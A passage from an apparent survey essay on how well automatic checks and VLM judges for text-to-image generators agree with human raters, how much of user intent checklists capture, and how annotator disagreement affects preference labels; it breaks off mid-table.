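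Most of the error comes from rejecting good images. GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's images, but people rejected only 6.9%. People therefore accepted at least 72% of the images GenEval rejected (17.7 of the 24.6 percentage points). *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators, reports a similar result. GenEval's detector rejected 227 of its images, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct. This is weaker evidence than the human audit because the judge was a model.

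Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to *benchmark drift*, meaning that generators changed while GenEval kept using a detector trained on COCO photographs. Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, just as it had labelled Bagel's dining table a bench.

But a gap would have opened even if the detector had remained as accurate as it was in 2023. Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict on 17% of images, good and bad alike, in line with the original 83% agreement. If people accept a share $H$ of the images, the gap is

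$$H - \left[0.83H + 0.17(1-H)\right] = 0.17\,(2H - 1)$$

Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel out when about half the images are good. When 93% are good, there are few bad images to accept wrongly, so little offsets the wrong rejections. This fixed error rate reproduces the small gaps for the oldest generators and much of the gaps' later growth, as the last column of the table shows.

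The gap is growing partly because the detector's old errors matter more now that most images are correct, and partly because it makes more errors on some new images. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini almost the same score, yet the gap is 11.0 points for Qwen-Image and 17.7 for Gemini, so the detector evidently makes more errors on Gemini's images. A better detector would help with both problems, but any check with a fixed error rate becomes less informative as generators approach perfect scores.

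Changes to a generator do not always make a check less accurate. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared an automatic colour check with the majority verdict of three raters on 300 images, some from a standard generator and some from two accelerated versions that need fewer steps. The check was 93.3% accurate for the standard generator and 89.5% and 90.7% accurate for the accelerated versions. These differences could easily be chance in a sample of 300. Accelerating a generator is also a much smaller change than three years of new generators.

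### Do vision-language models hold up better?

On GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues compared three ways of using the same VLM, Qwen3-VL. Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question for each atom and takes the geometric mean of the results, reached an AUROC of 94.5%. VQAScore, which uses a single question, reached 92.4%, and TIFA reached 91.6%.

The differences grow when the VLM is older. With Qwen2-VL, released in August 2024, VQAScore fell to 87.0%, but Soft-TIFA only to 93.0%. Asking this older VLM about one atom at a time instead of asking a single question therefore added 6 points, slightly more than VQAScore gained from using a VLM a year newer.

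VQAScore's agreement with people also falls as generators change. Kamath and colleagues tested it with three VLMs released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each VLM agreed well with people on generators older than itself and progressively less on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell much less, possibly because a question about one object is easier to answer in an unfamiliar kind of picture than a question about a whole scene. The researchers warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period.

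Despite its high AUROC, Soft-TIFA gives scores that are too high to use as pass rates. Its geometric mean for Gemini is 44.6, but people found that only 31.0% of Gemini's images met the whole prompt. It overrates all eight generators, by 2.7 to 13.6 points, so subtracting a constant would not correct the scores. Gemini leads Qwen-Image by 4.2 points according to people and by 10.8 according to Soft-TIFA.

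The inflation comes mainly from how the VLM's answers about single atoms are combined, not from the answers themselves, because the geometric mean can stay high even when one atom is wrong. With an arithmetic mean of the same answers, Gemini scores 82.8, close to the 84.4 that people give it.

The AUROC also overstates how useful these checks are as training rewards, because it compares images made for different prompts, whereas training compares images made for the same prompt. People accepted 58% of Gemini's images for prompts with three atoms and 4% for prompts with ten. Based on the acceptance rates at each length, a program that ignored the images and gave shorter prompts higher scores would reach an AUROC of about 75%, but it would be useless for training because it would give every image for a prompt the same score.

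Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, tested that harder task more directly. For each of 2,000 prompts, experts compared two images from different generators and chose the one that matched the prompt better, or called a tie. The researchers then calculated how well automatic scores separated the better image from the worse, excluding ties. They also ranked 16 generators by average automatic score and compared this ranking with the human one.

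| Method | Ranking two images (AUC, chance = 0.5) | Ranking 16 generators (correlation with people) |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Checklist | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Holistic judge, trained on expert reviews | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A check can rank generators well while often choosing the wrong image, because averaging over many images removes much of the error in individual scores. Training requires ranking individual images. The images in each training group come from a single generator and probably differ less than these pairs, which would make them even harder to rank. The checklist also did slightly worse than the holistic judge, perhaps because, as Liang and colleagues note, an image can satisfy every separate question and still look wrong as a whole.

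### When small errors add up

To measure the accuracy of the Arena-T2I Hard checklist, Ban and colleagues generated 100 images from real users' prompts, broke the prompts into 1,810 questions, and had one annotator answer them all. Gemini 3 Flash matched the annotator on 93.0% of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. Ban and colleagues chose Qwen for training because it is easier to run at that scale.

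A judge that is right 93% of the time can still make mistakes on most images. With 18 questions per image and independent errors, the chance that every answer is right is

$$0.93^{18} \approx 0.27$$

On average, about 1.3 answers per image would be wrong. The benchmark's own prompts have about 30 questions each, so the chance of every answer being right would fall to 11%.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult images, so more images are free of mistakes than if errors were independent. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM five questions about each image, of the form "Are there exactly four chairs?", each with a different number. The VLM answered 97.11% of the questions correctly and made no mistakes on 90.44% of the images, compared with the roughly 86% expected if errors were independent. The 27% is therefore better read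 as a pessimistic estimate.

How much a wrong answer matters depends on the scoring. If the reward is the share of "yes" answers, one wrong answer in 18 shifts it by about 0.06, and a wrong "yes" cancels out a wrong "no". If an image passes only when every answer is "yes", a single wrong answer can reverse the result.

The 93.0% figure is raw agreement, so some of it would arise by chance if most of the correct answers are "yes". It also comes from only one annotator, so it can't be compared with how well two people would agree. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3 medium, which is older than the generators the benchmark now ranks. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) used more recent generators, Nano Banana 2 and Emu3.5, and found that four VLM judges agreed with people on 85.4% to 88.4% of checklist questions. But its images had to combine material from several reference pictures, so the lower figures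 may reflect a harder task rather than newer generators.

### Agreement by skill

Agreement also varies widely between the things a check tests, which an overall percentage doesn't show. The kappas below come from different sets of images, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Skill | Check | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of one object | GenEval detector | About 0 | |
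| Colour of one object | GenEval's CLIP step | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Colours of two objects | GenEval's CLIP step | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counting, 2023 | GenEval detector | 0.65 | |
| Counting, 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B, best set-up | 0.76 | 0.84 |

*Objects* are in principle the easiest to verify, despite the kappa of 0. VLMs handle objects in unfamiliar settings better than GenEval's detector does.

*Colour* is harder to check than it seems because many objects have no single colour. In *DefaultShift*, the colour check was right in 91.2% of clear cases, but only 87% of cases were clear. Counting the unclear cases as errors lowers its accuracy to 79.3%. The background check was right in 87.0% of clear cases, or 71.3% if unclear cases count as errors.

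Judgments of *position* depend on how people interpret the words. Kamath and colleagues told their raters to accept "above" if an object was higher either in the depicted scene or in the flat image, and to accept "left of" even if the object was also behind the other. A rule based on bounding boxes measures only positions in the flat image. Soft-TIFA's position scores agree more closely with people's.

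In GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA and people disagree most on verbs such as "chasing" and "playing with". Averaged over Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people gave these atoms a score of 65.0, and Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4. Breaking up the prompt does not help, because "chasing" is already a single atom and the VLM misjudges it.

For *text*, Liang and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that VLMs tend to read a misspelt word as the correct one, which inflates the score. They therefore combine ordinary OCR with a VLM specially trained to notice malformed characters. Their comparison with human experts used only prompts from the general half of the benchmark, so it does not show how well these text checks agree with people.

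### Counting in detail

The most thorough recent audit covers counting. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published human labels for 6,240 images generated by Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. The prompts asked for a specific number of whole objects, such as chairs or traffic lights, or of parts, such as the drawers of a dresser or the leaflets of a clover. The researchers compared five open VLMs, each used in four ways: with or without labelled examples, and with or without the option of rejecting an image as impossible to count.

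When two annotators both considered an image countable, they gave the same count in 98.39% of cases. They agreed less often on whether an image was countable, for instance when objects merged or were malformed.

With examples and the option to reject, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-27B both came within 3 points of the human pass rate, but Gemma's kappa was 0.28 and Qwen's was 0.76. An object detector trained for the purpose had a pass rate only 4.6 points too high, but its kappa was only 0.02 because it was far too strict about phones and chairs and far too lenient about traffic lights. A similar detector trained on parts reached a kappa of 0.86, roughly as good as a second person. A specialised check can evidently match people on regular, well-separated shapes if its developers have labelled examples to train it with.

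The VLMs' largest errors came from accepting bad images. FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole, and the annotators found only 15.56% of its traffic-light images countable. Several VLMs still returned a plausible number, and their pass rates exceeded the human rate by more than 70 percentage points. Part of this disagreement comes from the annotators' counting rule. The annotators, who also wrote the paper, counted only lights with one head on one pole, and another person might accept some of the images they rejected.

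These errors distort comparisons between generators. Human raters put Qwen-Image-2512 25.4 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev. All 20 combinations of VLM and method shrank that lead, and one almost erased it. People also ranked Z-Image above FLUX.2-dev, but all four ways of using the one VLM tested reversed the order. The reversal is less certain than the shrinking lead, because the human ranking changes if the traffic lights are left out.

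The problem persisted with larger models. On clover and traffic lights, the two hardest cases, GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.43. GPT-5.5 counted clover leaflets correctly in only 59.92% of the images where they could be counted.

Minor technical choices can matter as much as the choice of model. In one test, adding examples lowered kappa from 0.69 to 0.33 when the program placed the example images before the text, away from their labels. Kappa hardly changed when each example was next to its label. An agreement figure therefore applies to a VLM together with its instructions and software, and developers need to measure agreement again if they change any of these.

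### How the prompts and the questions to raters change the result

The human ratings used for comparison also vary. For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 ratings of images from four generators. Their raters used four methods: scoring an image from 1 to 5, marking which words of the prompt it matched, answering a checklist, or choosing between two images.

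The rating method could change which image generator ranked higher. On prompts drawn from existing collections, raters found Imagen worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they gave scores or marked words, but better when they answered checklists or chose between images. On a second set of prompts, which the researchers built to test specific skills, raters favoured Imagen under all four methods.

For example, raters who directly scored images for the prompt "a bridge with no cars on it" gave three of the four generators full marks. The checklist asked whether there were cars and apparently treated "yes" as the right answer. Human raters who answered that question correctly produced scores of only 0.5 for the same images. A perfect VLM would have produced the same low score, because the fault was in the question.

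Better questions improved agreement with people even when the VLM stayed the same. Wiles and colleagues started from a TIFA-style check whose correlation with people's 1-to-5 scores was 0.32. Making the questions cover the whole prompt raised the correlation to 0.34, and using the VLM's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers raised it to 0.42. Removing questions about things the prompt never mentioned raised it to 0.51.

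Which check looks best also depends on the rating method. DSG, the checklist with dependencies, followed people's scores much better than PyramidCLIP, which compares the whole image with the whole prompt. But when raters chose between two images, PyramidCLIP predicted their choices better, with 64.3% accuracy against DSG's 49.6% on the prompts from existing collections. Even human scores predicted these choices only about 70% of the time. A check that matched one kind of rating perfectly would therefore still disagree with the other, even though neither measures overall preference.

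*EvalMuse-40K*, by Han, Fan and colleagues, is the largest collection of human judgments of individual prompt elements. It contains 40,000 images from 20 generators and more than a million annotations. Half of the prompts came from real users, and GPT-4 wrote the other half to test particular skills. Without further training, VLMs with one to eight billion parameters judged only 64% to 68% of the elements correctly.

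The best of the untrained VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL, judged 71.4% of the elements correctly on synthetic prompts and 67.1% on real ones, far below the 93% for the Arena-T2I Hard checklist. The VLMs were smaller and older, and the generators satisfied only about half of the elements in most categories, so a VLM gained little by usually answering "yes". Because real prompts were harder to check, validation on templates or synthetic prompts, as with GenEval and GenEval 2, may overstate how well a check works on what users type.

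Training on people's answers made the check more accurate. Han and colleagues trained a small VLM, the two-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, on three quarters of the collection and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 76.4%. This gain depended on human raters first labelling tens of thousands of images.

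## How much of what people want can be put as a check?

A check's coverage is harder to measure than its agreement with people, because nobody has a complete list of what a user wants. Researchers can only estimate coverage indirectly, by going through individual prompts or by comparing checks with people's overall choices.

### Sorting one request

Ban and colleagues published every question that their post-training system used for two real prompts. One prompt is for a colouring-book page in portrait format, 8.5 by 11 inches at 300 dots per inch, with a half-inch margin. It should show a symmetrical mandala with repeating patterns, made from the charms of a lullaby mobile (moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys). Language models turned this prompt into 16 questions about what the image should contain and five "constraint" questions meant to detect what it should not. The table compares these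 questions with the most exact test that seems possible for each demand.

| Demand | Most exact test | Question used |
|---|---|---|
| Page size and resolution | Program: 2,550 × 3,300 pixels | Is it in portrait orientation? |
| Half-inch margin | Program: 150 blank pixels on each side | Is a margin visible? |
| Symmetry | Program: compare the image with a mirrored copy | Is the mandala symmetrical? |
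| Line art on white | Program: count the coloured pixels | Is it in colouring-book style, on plain white? |
| Moons, skulls, cassettes, keys | Detector with no fixed list of categories, or a VLM | One question for each |
| Charms form the mandala, skulls are tiny | VLM | One question for each |
| Resemblance to a lullaby mobile | VLM, though people may differ | One question |
| Nothing unrequested | VLM | One question for all possible additions |
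| Pleasant to colour in, skulls gentle enough for a lullaby | None | None |

The questions are least precise about the properties that a program could most easily measure. A program could measure the margin to the pixel, but the question only tests whether there is one, and no question tests the resolution. The language model was told to write questions about visual attributes, and a VLM can't read inches off a picture. The system also generated only square images, so the question about portrait orientation couldn't separate better images from worse ones.

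The other prompt is for a round, ultra-modern logo about space and science for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV. OCR can check the name letter by letter, and a VLM can look for space and science motifs. YouTube shows a channel's logo as a small icon, so the name also has to be legible at that size. A human designer would probably think of this, but none of the questions covers legibility at icon size.

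Some demands can be phrased as yes-or-no questions but remain almost as hard to verify. "Does the logo have a sophisticated appearance?" is on the list, but two people can answer it differently, and if two logos both get a "yes", the answers don't show which is better. In the Arena-T2I Hard project, Ban and colleagues show how three VLMs, each questioned in two ways, answered questions about one image of the Hindu god Vishnu. All six sets of answers were "yes" on the serene expression, the divine aura and the warm, ethereal lighting, but they differed on which hand held the sword or the bow. The answers about mood might all be right, but questions that nearly every image passes provide little training signal.

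That prompt also contradicts itself, because it describes Vishnu as both standing and sitting on a throne. The checklist includes only sitting, so an image of Vishnu standing would lose a point even though the user asked for that too.

Ban and colleagues also tested whether questions can capture taste. They had a language model write about ten questions per prompt, with separate questions on composition, lighting, colour harmony and rendering quality. When these questions replaced PickScore as the aesthetic part of the reward, the trained generator did 1.7 percentage points worse in comparisons judged by a VLM, and the process took roughly ten times as much computation. The small difference suggests that the questions capture much of what PickScore measures, but it doesn't show that they capture what people find beautiful, since PickScore only approximates people's preferences and the judge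 was a model.

### Do the most faithful generators win the most votes?

If people cared only about faithfulness, the generators that satisfy the most questions would also win the most votes. Arena-T2I Hard allows a rough test of this. Ban and colleagues selected its 310 arena prompts by hand for their length and number of questions, so they contain more checkable demands than ordinary arena prompts, with an average of 31 questions compared with 18.

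The 11 generators satisfied between 52.3% and 85.5% of the questions. On two older benchmarks with simpler prompts, DPG-Bench and DSG, the same generators all scored between 84% and 97%. The table ranks the generators by Arena-T2I Hard score and also shows their rank among the 11 by public votes.

| Generator | Faithfulness | Place | Arena score | Place by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1 | 1244 | 1 |
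| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 2 | 1170 | 3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 3 | 1242 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 4 | 1109 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 5.5 | 1132 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 5.5 | 1152 | 4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 7 | 1115 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 8 | 1148 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 9 | 1130 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 10 | 1151 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 11 | 1049 | 11 |

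Ban and colleagues call public rank "a weak proxy for faithfulness" and conclude that people sometimes put aesthetics before details of the prompt. They don't give a rank correlation, but it follows from the table. If $d$ is the difference between a generator's two places and $n$ is the number of generators, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 76.5}{11 \times 120} \approx 0.65$$

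A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation, so 0.65 is moderate, and "weak" understates it. The figure is very uncertain because there are only 11 generators, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Recraft V4 alone accounts for 36 of the 76.5 in the sum of squared rank differences, and without it the correlation rises to 0.79. Some ranks also depend on tiny differences in score. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, HunyuanImage and Imagen 4 Ultra are within four Elo points of one another, which is about the margin of error.

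The contrast between Recraft and HunyuanImage is the clearest sign that votes depend on something besides faithfulness. Recraft satisfies 79% of the questions and HunyuanImage 61%, yet HunyuanImage leads by 42 Elo points, which means people would choose its image about 56% of the time. They may find its images more attractive. The votes also cover all kinds of arena prompts, most of them much simpler than the 310 in the benchmark. On DPG-Bench, Recraft's lead in faithfulness shrinks from 18 points to one, and on DSG to eight. When two images both contain nearly everything the user asked for, the user has to choose between them on other grounds, even if they care a great deal about faithfulness.

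The comparison shows only that generators good at following long prompts tend to be popular, though there can be large exceptions. It can't show how much weight people give to faithfulness, because no one collected votes and checklist scores for the same images.

### Predicting the overall choice

A more direct test is to show an evaluator two images and see whether it picks the one people preferred. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 such pairs for text-to-image generation. People judged each image as a whole, including its fit to the prompt, technical quality and appeal.

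| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Holistic judge | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | Holistic judge | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Holistic judge | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | Check with one question | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Holistic judge | 50.4% |

Because guessing gives 50%, an evaluator could reach 58.3% by recognising the right answer for only 17% of pairs and guessing on the rest. To reach 74.4%, it would need to recognise the right answer for 49%. Human annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the pairs.

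That human figure depends partly on how Hu and colleagues chose the pairs. First, nine VLMs judged every pair in both orders. If at least 90% of their verdicts favoured the same image, the researchers discarded the pair as too easy. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers removed pairs whose ratings were far apart, averaged close to the middle or produced a tie. About half of the annotated pairs remained.

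The first filter removed many pairs that an automatic judge would probably have got right, so the judges' accuracy on ordinary pairs should be higher. The second filter removed pairs on which people disagreed, so people's agreement on ordinary pairs should be lower. The 21-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and human annotators therefore overstates how far the best judge falls short in everyday use, but it does show that the judge gets many pairs wrong where people agree.

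VQAScore's 58.3% accuracy reflects the weakness of its VLM as well as the narrowness of its question, so it may understate how much of people's preference a faithfulness check can explain. Hu and colleagues ran VQAScore on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM from 2025. The same VLM reached only 50.4% as a holistic judge, and HPSv3, which is built on it, reached 60.2%. The two-point gap between HPSv3 and VQAScore could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000 pairs. To separate the effect of the VLM from that of the question, researchers would have to run a detailed checklist on the same pairs with a VLM as strong as Gemini 3 Pro.

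In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs across all tasks, both outputs came from the same model, as they do in a training group. Gemini 3 Pro was 70.4% accurate on same-model image pairs and 79.7% accurate on image pairs from different models. Qwen3-VL-32B was 59.1% and 71.0% accurate, respectively.

Running a judge repeatedly hardly helps. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, accuracy across their four tasks rose by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models they tested, and not at all for the Qwen3-VL models. A majority vote would remove many random mistakes, so the judges seem to miss the same things each time or to apply different standards from people.

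### Writing the criteria for each prompt

Newer evaluators try to increase coverage by working out which criteria people apply and how much each one counts. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, started with 256 pairs of images and people's choices between them. A VLM explained each choice and turned its explanations into general rules. Another step scored both images under every rule, using the VLM's probability of "yes", and fitted weights $w_j$ so that the total

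$$s(\text{image}) = \sum_j w_j \, P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{rule } j, \text{prompt}, \text{image})$$

would predict the choices. The fitting procedure sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. The VLM then examines pairs that the remaining rules still rank wrongly and proposes new rules for what they miss. Human choices thus decide which questions are worth asking, whereas in an ordinary checklist a language model decides this from the prompt alone.

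Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, instead trained a model with nine billion parameters to write new criteria for each prompt, about four on average. It gives each criterion a weight, describes what each score from 0 to 4 means, and scores both images. For the colouring page, it might produce something like this hypothetical example:

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
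| All the charms are present | 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Clean shapes that are easy to colour | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Symmetry | 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **3.0** | **3.3** |

Image B wins, although image A would win if all three criteria counted equally. The second criterion also covers something that none of the 21 questions about the colouring page tested.

RubricRM reached 72.0% on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and Kao and colleagues report 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both scores are below the 74.4% of the much larger Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, but RubricRM comes notably close for a model with nine billion parameters. It still doesn't remove the need for human raters, because Kan and colleagues trained it on 31,835 pairs with recorded human preferences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the human choice before writing the criteria that the model learned to imitate.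 The criteria are readable, but a plausible criterion written to explain a known choice may not be the rater's reason for it.

### What the prompt did not ask for

A checklist for faithfulness tests whether requested things are present. The instructions for the Arena-T2I Hard questions forbid questions about anything the prompt neither mentions nor implies. An image can therefore pass every question and still contain things the user didn't want.

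In an example from Ban and colleagues' post-training project, the prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on faithfulness and human preference also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes it easier to see that the picture contains a toy, but it spoils the idea.

Preference models don't reliably catch such additions either. Kao and colleagues describe a case where the prompt was only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained with HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

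Testing for absence is harder than testing for presence because there is no limit to what a model could add. Whether an addition is unwanted also depends on the user's intent. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome flowers or a distant figure, but someone who asks for a logo with no background doesn't want either. Ban and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify each of their 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom it leaves the model.

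| Class | Example | Share of prompts | Constraint questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A pixel-art trading spaceship seen from above, with no background | 31.4% | Explicit prohibitions, background, style, and one question about any unrequested content |
| Neutral | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named features | 44.4% | Explicit constraints only |
| Open | A cat in red moccasins | 24.1% | None |

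Classification failed for the remaining 12 prompts. The constraint questions count towards the reward only for strict prompts, because applying them to every prompt gave worse results. So for more than two thirds of the prompts, no constraint question about unwanted additions counts towards the reward. Even an explicit prohibition in a neutral prompt affects this reward only if the faithfulness checklist includes it.

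In each of the two published examples, two of the five constraint questions test for something that should be present, such as the exact name on the logo, rather than something that should be absent. The last and broadest question in both lists tests whether the image is free of "prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that the prompt did not request. To answer it, a VLM has to decide what counts as prominent and what the request implies. A mandala, for example, consists largely of decorative details, and the prompt names only some of them.

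The approach also depends on classifying the prompt correctly. The table gives the full results of the researchers' blind audit of 400 prompts, comparing their final labels with the classifier's.

| Human label | Classifier: strict | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 21 | 1 |
| Neutral | 12 | 128 | 36 |
| Open | 8 | 11 | 83 |

They agreed on 311 prompts, or 77.8%, with a kappa of 0.66. Over half of the disagreements were about whether a prompt was neutral or open, which makes no difference to the reward. They agreed on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.75.

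Among the remaining errors, the classifier missed 22 of the 122 prompts that people considered strict, and in those cases training does not penalize additions. It also labelled 20 prompts strict that people did not, including eight that they considered open. For those eight, training would discourage the embellishment that the prompt invites. The labellers had not written the prompts, so their labels are also guesses about what the users wanted.

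Users can reduce the guessing by stating what matters to them. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which each pair of outputs comes with a written criterion, and the better output is the one that satisfies it. The nine tasks span text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, chose correctly between the first output, the second and a tie in 66.5% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but stating the criterion clearly evidently did not guarantee a correct verdict.

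## What if the people themselves disagree?

The comparisons so far treat "people" as one standard, but in practice that means a particular group, such as three annotators or a team of contractors. Another group might judge the same images differently, and a verifier can't match both. Developers who replace raters with a verifier therefore also decide whose judgment to reproduce.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and real differences

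Suppose ten people compare two images for the prompt "a bright kitchen". Seven choose a sunlit white kitchen and three choose a colourful one. One of the three clicked without looking. Another took "bright" to mean colourful. The last understood the prompt as the majority did, but liked the colourful kitchen better.

The developers see only a vote of seven to three. An attention check could remove the careless vote, and a clearer prompt would settle what "bright" means. But the person who preferred the other kitchen made no mistake, so removing that vote makes the data less accurate.

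Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, make a similar distinction for safety labels. They recommend better training and quality control when people make mistakes, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. To tell these causes apart, they took 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled as safe or unsafe, fitted a few simple rules to each person's labels, and compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

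Some annotators mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. Judgments also differed between groups. In one conversation, the chatbot responded kindly to a user who argued that the Earth is flat, then changed the subject. Millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

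People can also disagree with their earlier selves. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some of the images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. The researchers found that the annotator's sensitivity to errors in how the images represented the community had shifted, and that the images themselves were clear enough. A verifier fitted to the first ratings would keep applying the old standard.

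### How often raters prefer the same image

Two raters agree on about 90% of factual questions about simple images, but much less often on which image is better. The table shows agreement before any contested pairs were filtered out. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Collection | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Two annotators | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | Two of the researchers | 71.2% |
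| Human Preference Dataset v2 | Two annotators | 78.1% |
| Human Preference Dataset v2 | One annotator and the average ranking | 85.0% |

Xu and colleagues, who published the ImageReward figures, also report that single annotators matched the majority only 53.9% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% agreement between individual annotators, because a person should normally match the majority more often than they match one other person.

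The higher figures come from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which compared images from nine generators of very different quality. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The lower figure is probably the better guide for training, where the images compared tend to be similar in quality. Multimodal RewardBench 2 reports 95.3% agreement, but only on the pairs left after the researchers removed contested ones.

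Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for their newer collection and 59.9% for Human Preference Dataset v2. Wu and colleagues found 78.1% for Human Preference Dataset v2, so the two groups evidently used different measures, and the 76.5% doesn't belong in the table.

Agreement on scores is also limited. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three raters scored each image on a five-point scale. Their scores were identical for about 25% of images and within one point of each other for about 85%. Part of the difference comes from how people use the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied expert judgments of aesthetics, the average score ranged from 2.30 for one annotator to 3.65 for another. Choosing between two images avoids this problem, and the experts' rankings agreed more closely under that method. Even then, some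 annotators never called a tie, while one did so for 25.7% of pairs.

### What a majority label discards

If a share $q$ of people prefer image A to image B, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With a 60/40 split, the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, barely better than chance level. The table compares this split with two clearer ones. The score gap is the difference in scores that a preference model would learn under the Bradley–Terry formula if trained on every individual vote.

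| People who prefer A | Two people agree | Score gap from individual votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.41 | A |
| 78% | 66% | 1.27 | A |
| 95% | 91% | 2.94 | A |

The majority label is the same whether 40% of people disagreed with it or only 5%, so a preference model trained on that label instead of the votes can't learn how much people disagreed about each pair. Its training loss keeps falling as it scores the majority's choice further above the alternative, which pushes it toward more confidence even about contested pairs.

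More complicated voting rules can discard even more. *TIT-Score* (2025) collected 15 votes per pair and allowed ties. An image can win with 75% of the non-tie votes if there are at least eight of them. With six votes for A, two for B and seven ties, A wins although nine of the 15 people did not prefer it.

Ma and colleagues avoid forcing a label on contested pairs by leaving them out of training. Of their newly annotated pairs, they trained HPSv3 only on those with a confidence of at least 95%. But the model still has to score contested pairs when developers use it as a reward. It estimates an uncertainty for each score, but they introduced this to handle annotators' uncertainty and errors, not differences in taste. They also did not record annotators' age, ethnicity or cultural background, so nobody can check whether the outvoted annotators shared any of these traits.

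*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing every annotator's label, as courts publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding majority ruling. Developers could then train a preference model on how annotators actually split, but the generator's outputs might still not reflect the minority's preferences. If a training group contains only images A and B, and A scores higher, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the score gap is 0.41 or 2.94. Training makes A more likely in both cases, and only the KL penalty limits the shift.

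Following the majority is defensible. If 60% of people prefer image A to image B, a generator that always draws A gives people the image they prefer 60% of the time, whereas one that draws A and B equally often does so only 50% of the time. To do better than 60%, the generator would need to know who is asking. Majority preference is a less convincing standard for judging harm, because the minority may be the people the image demeans.

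### Who considers an image harmful?

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on such disagreement. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images with their prompts, taken from a public challenge in which people tried to get harmful images from harmless-looking prompts. The main analysis uses 31,980 ratings from 637 people. The researchers recruited similar numbers from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic categories. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

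Overall reliability, measured on a scale like kappa's, was only 0.24. The groups differed, but not by much:

| Comparison | Chance of a higher rating, harm to self | Chance of a higher rating, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
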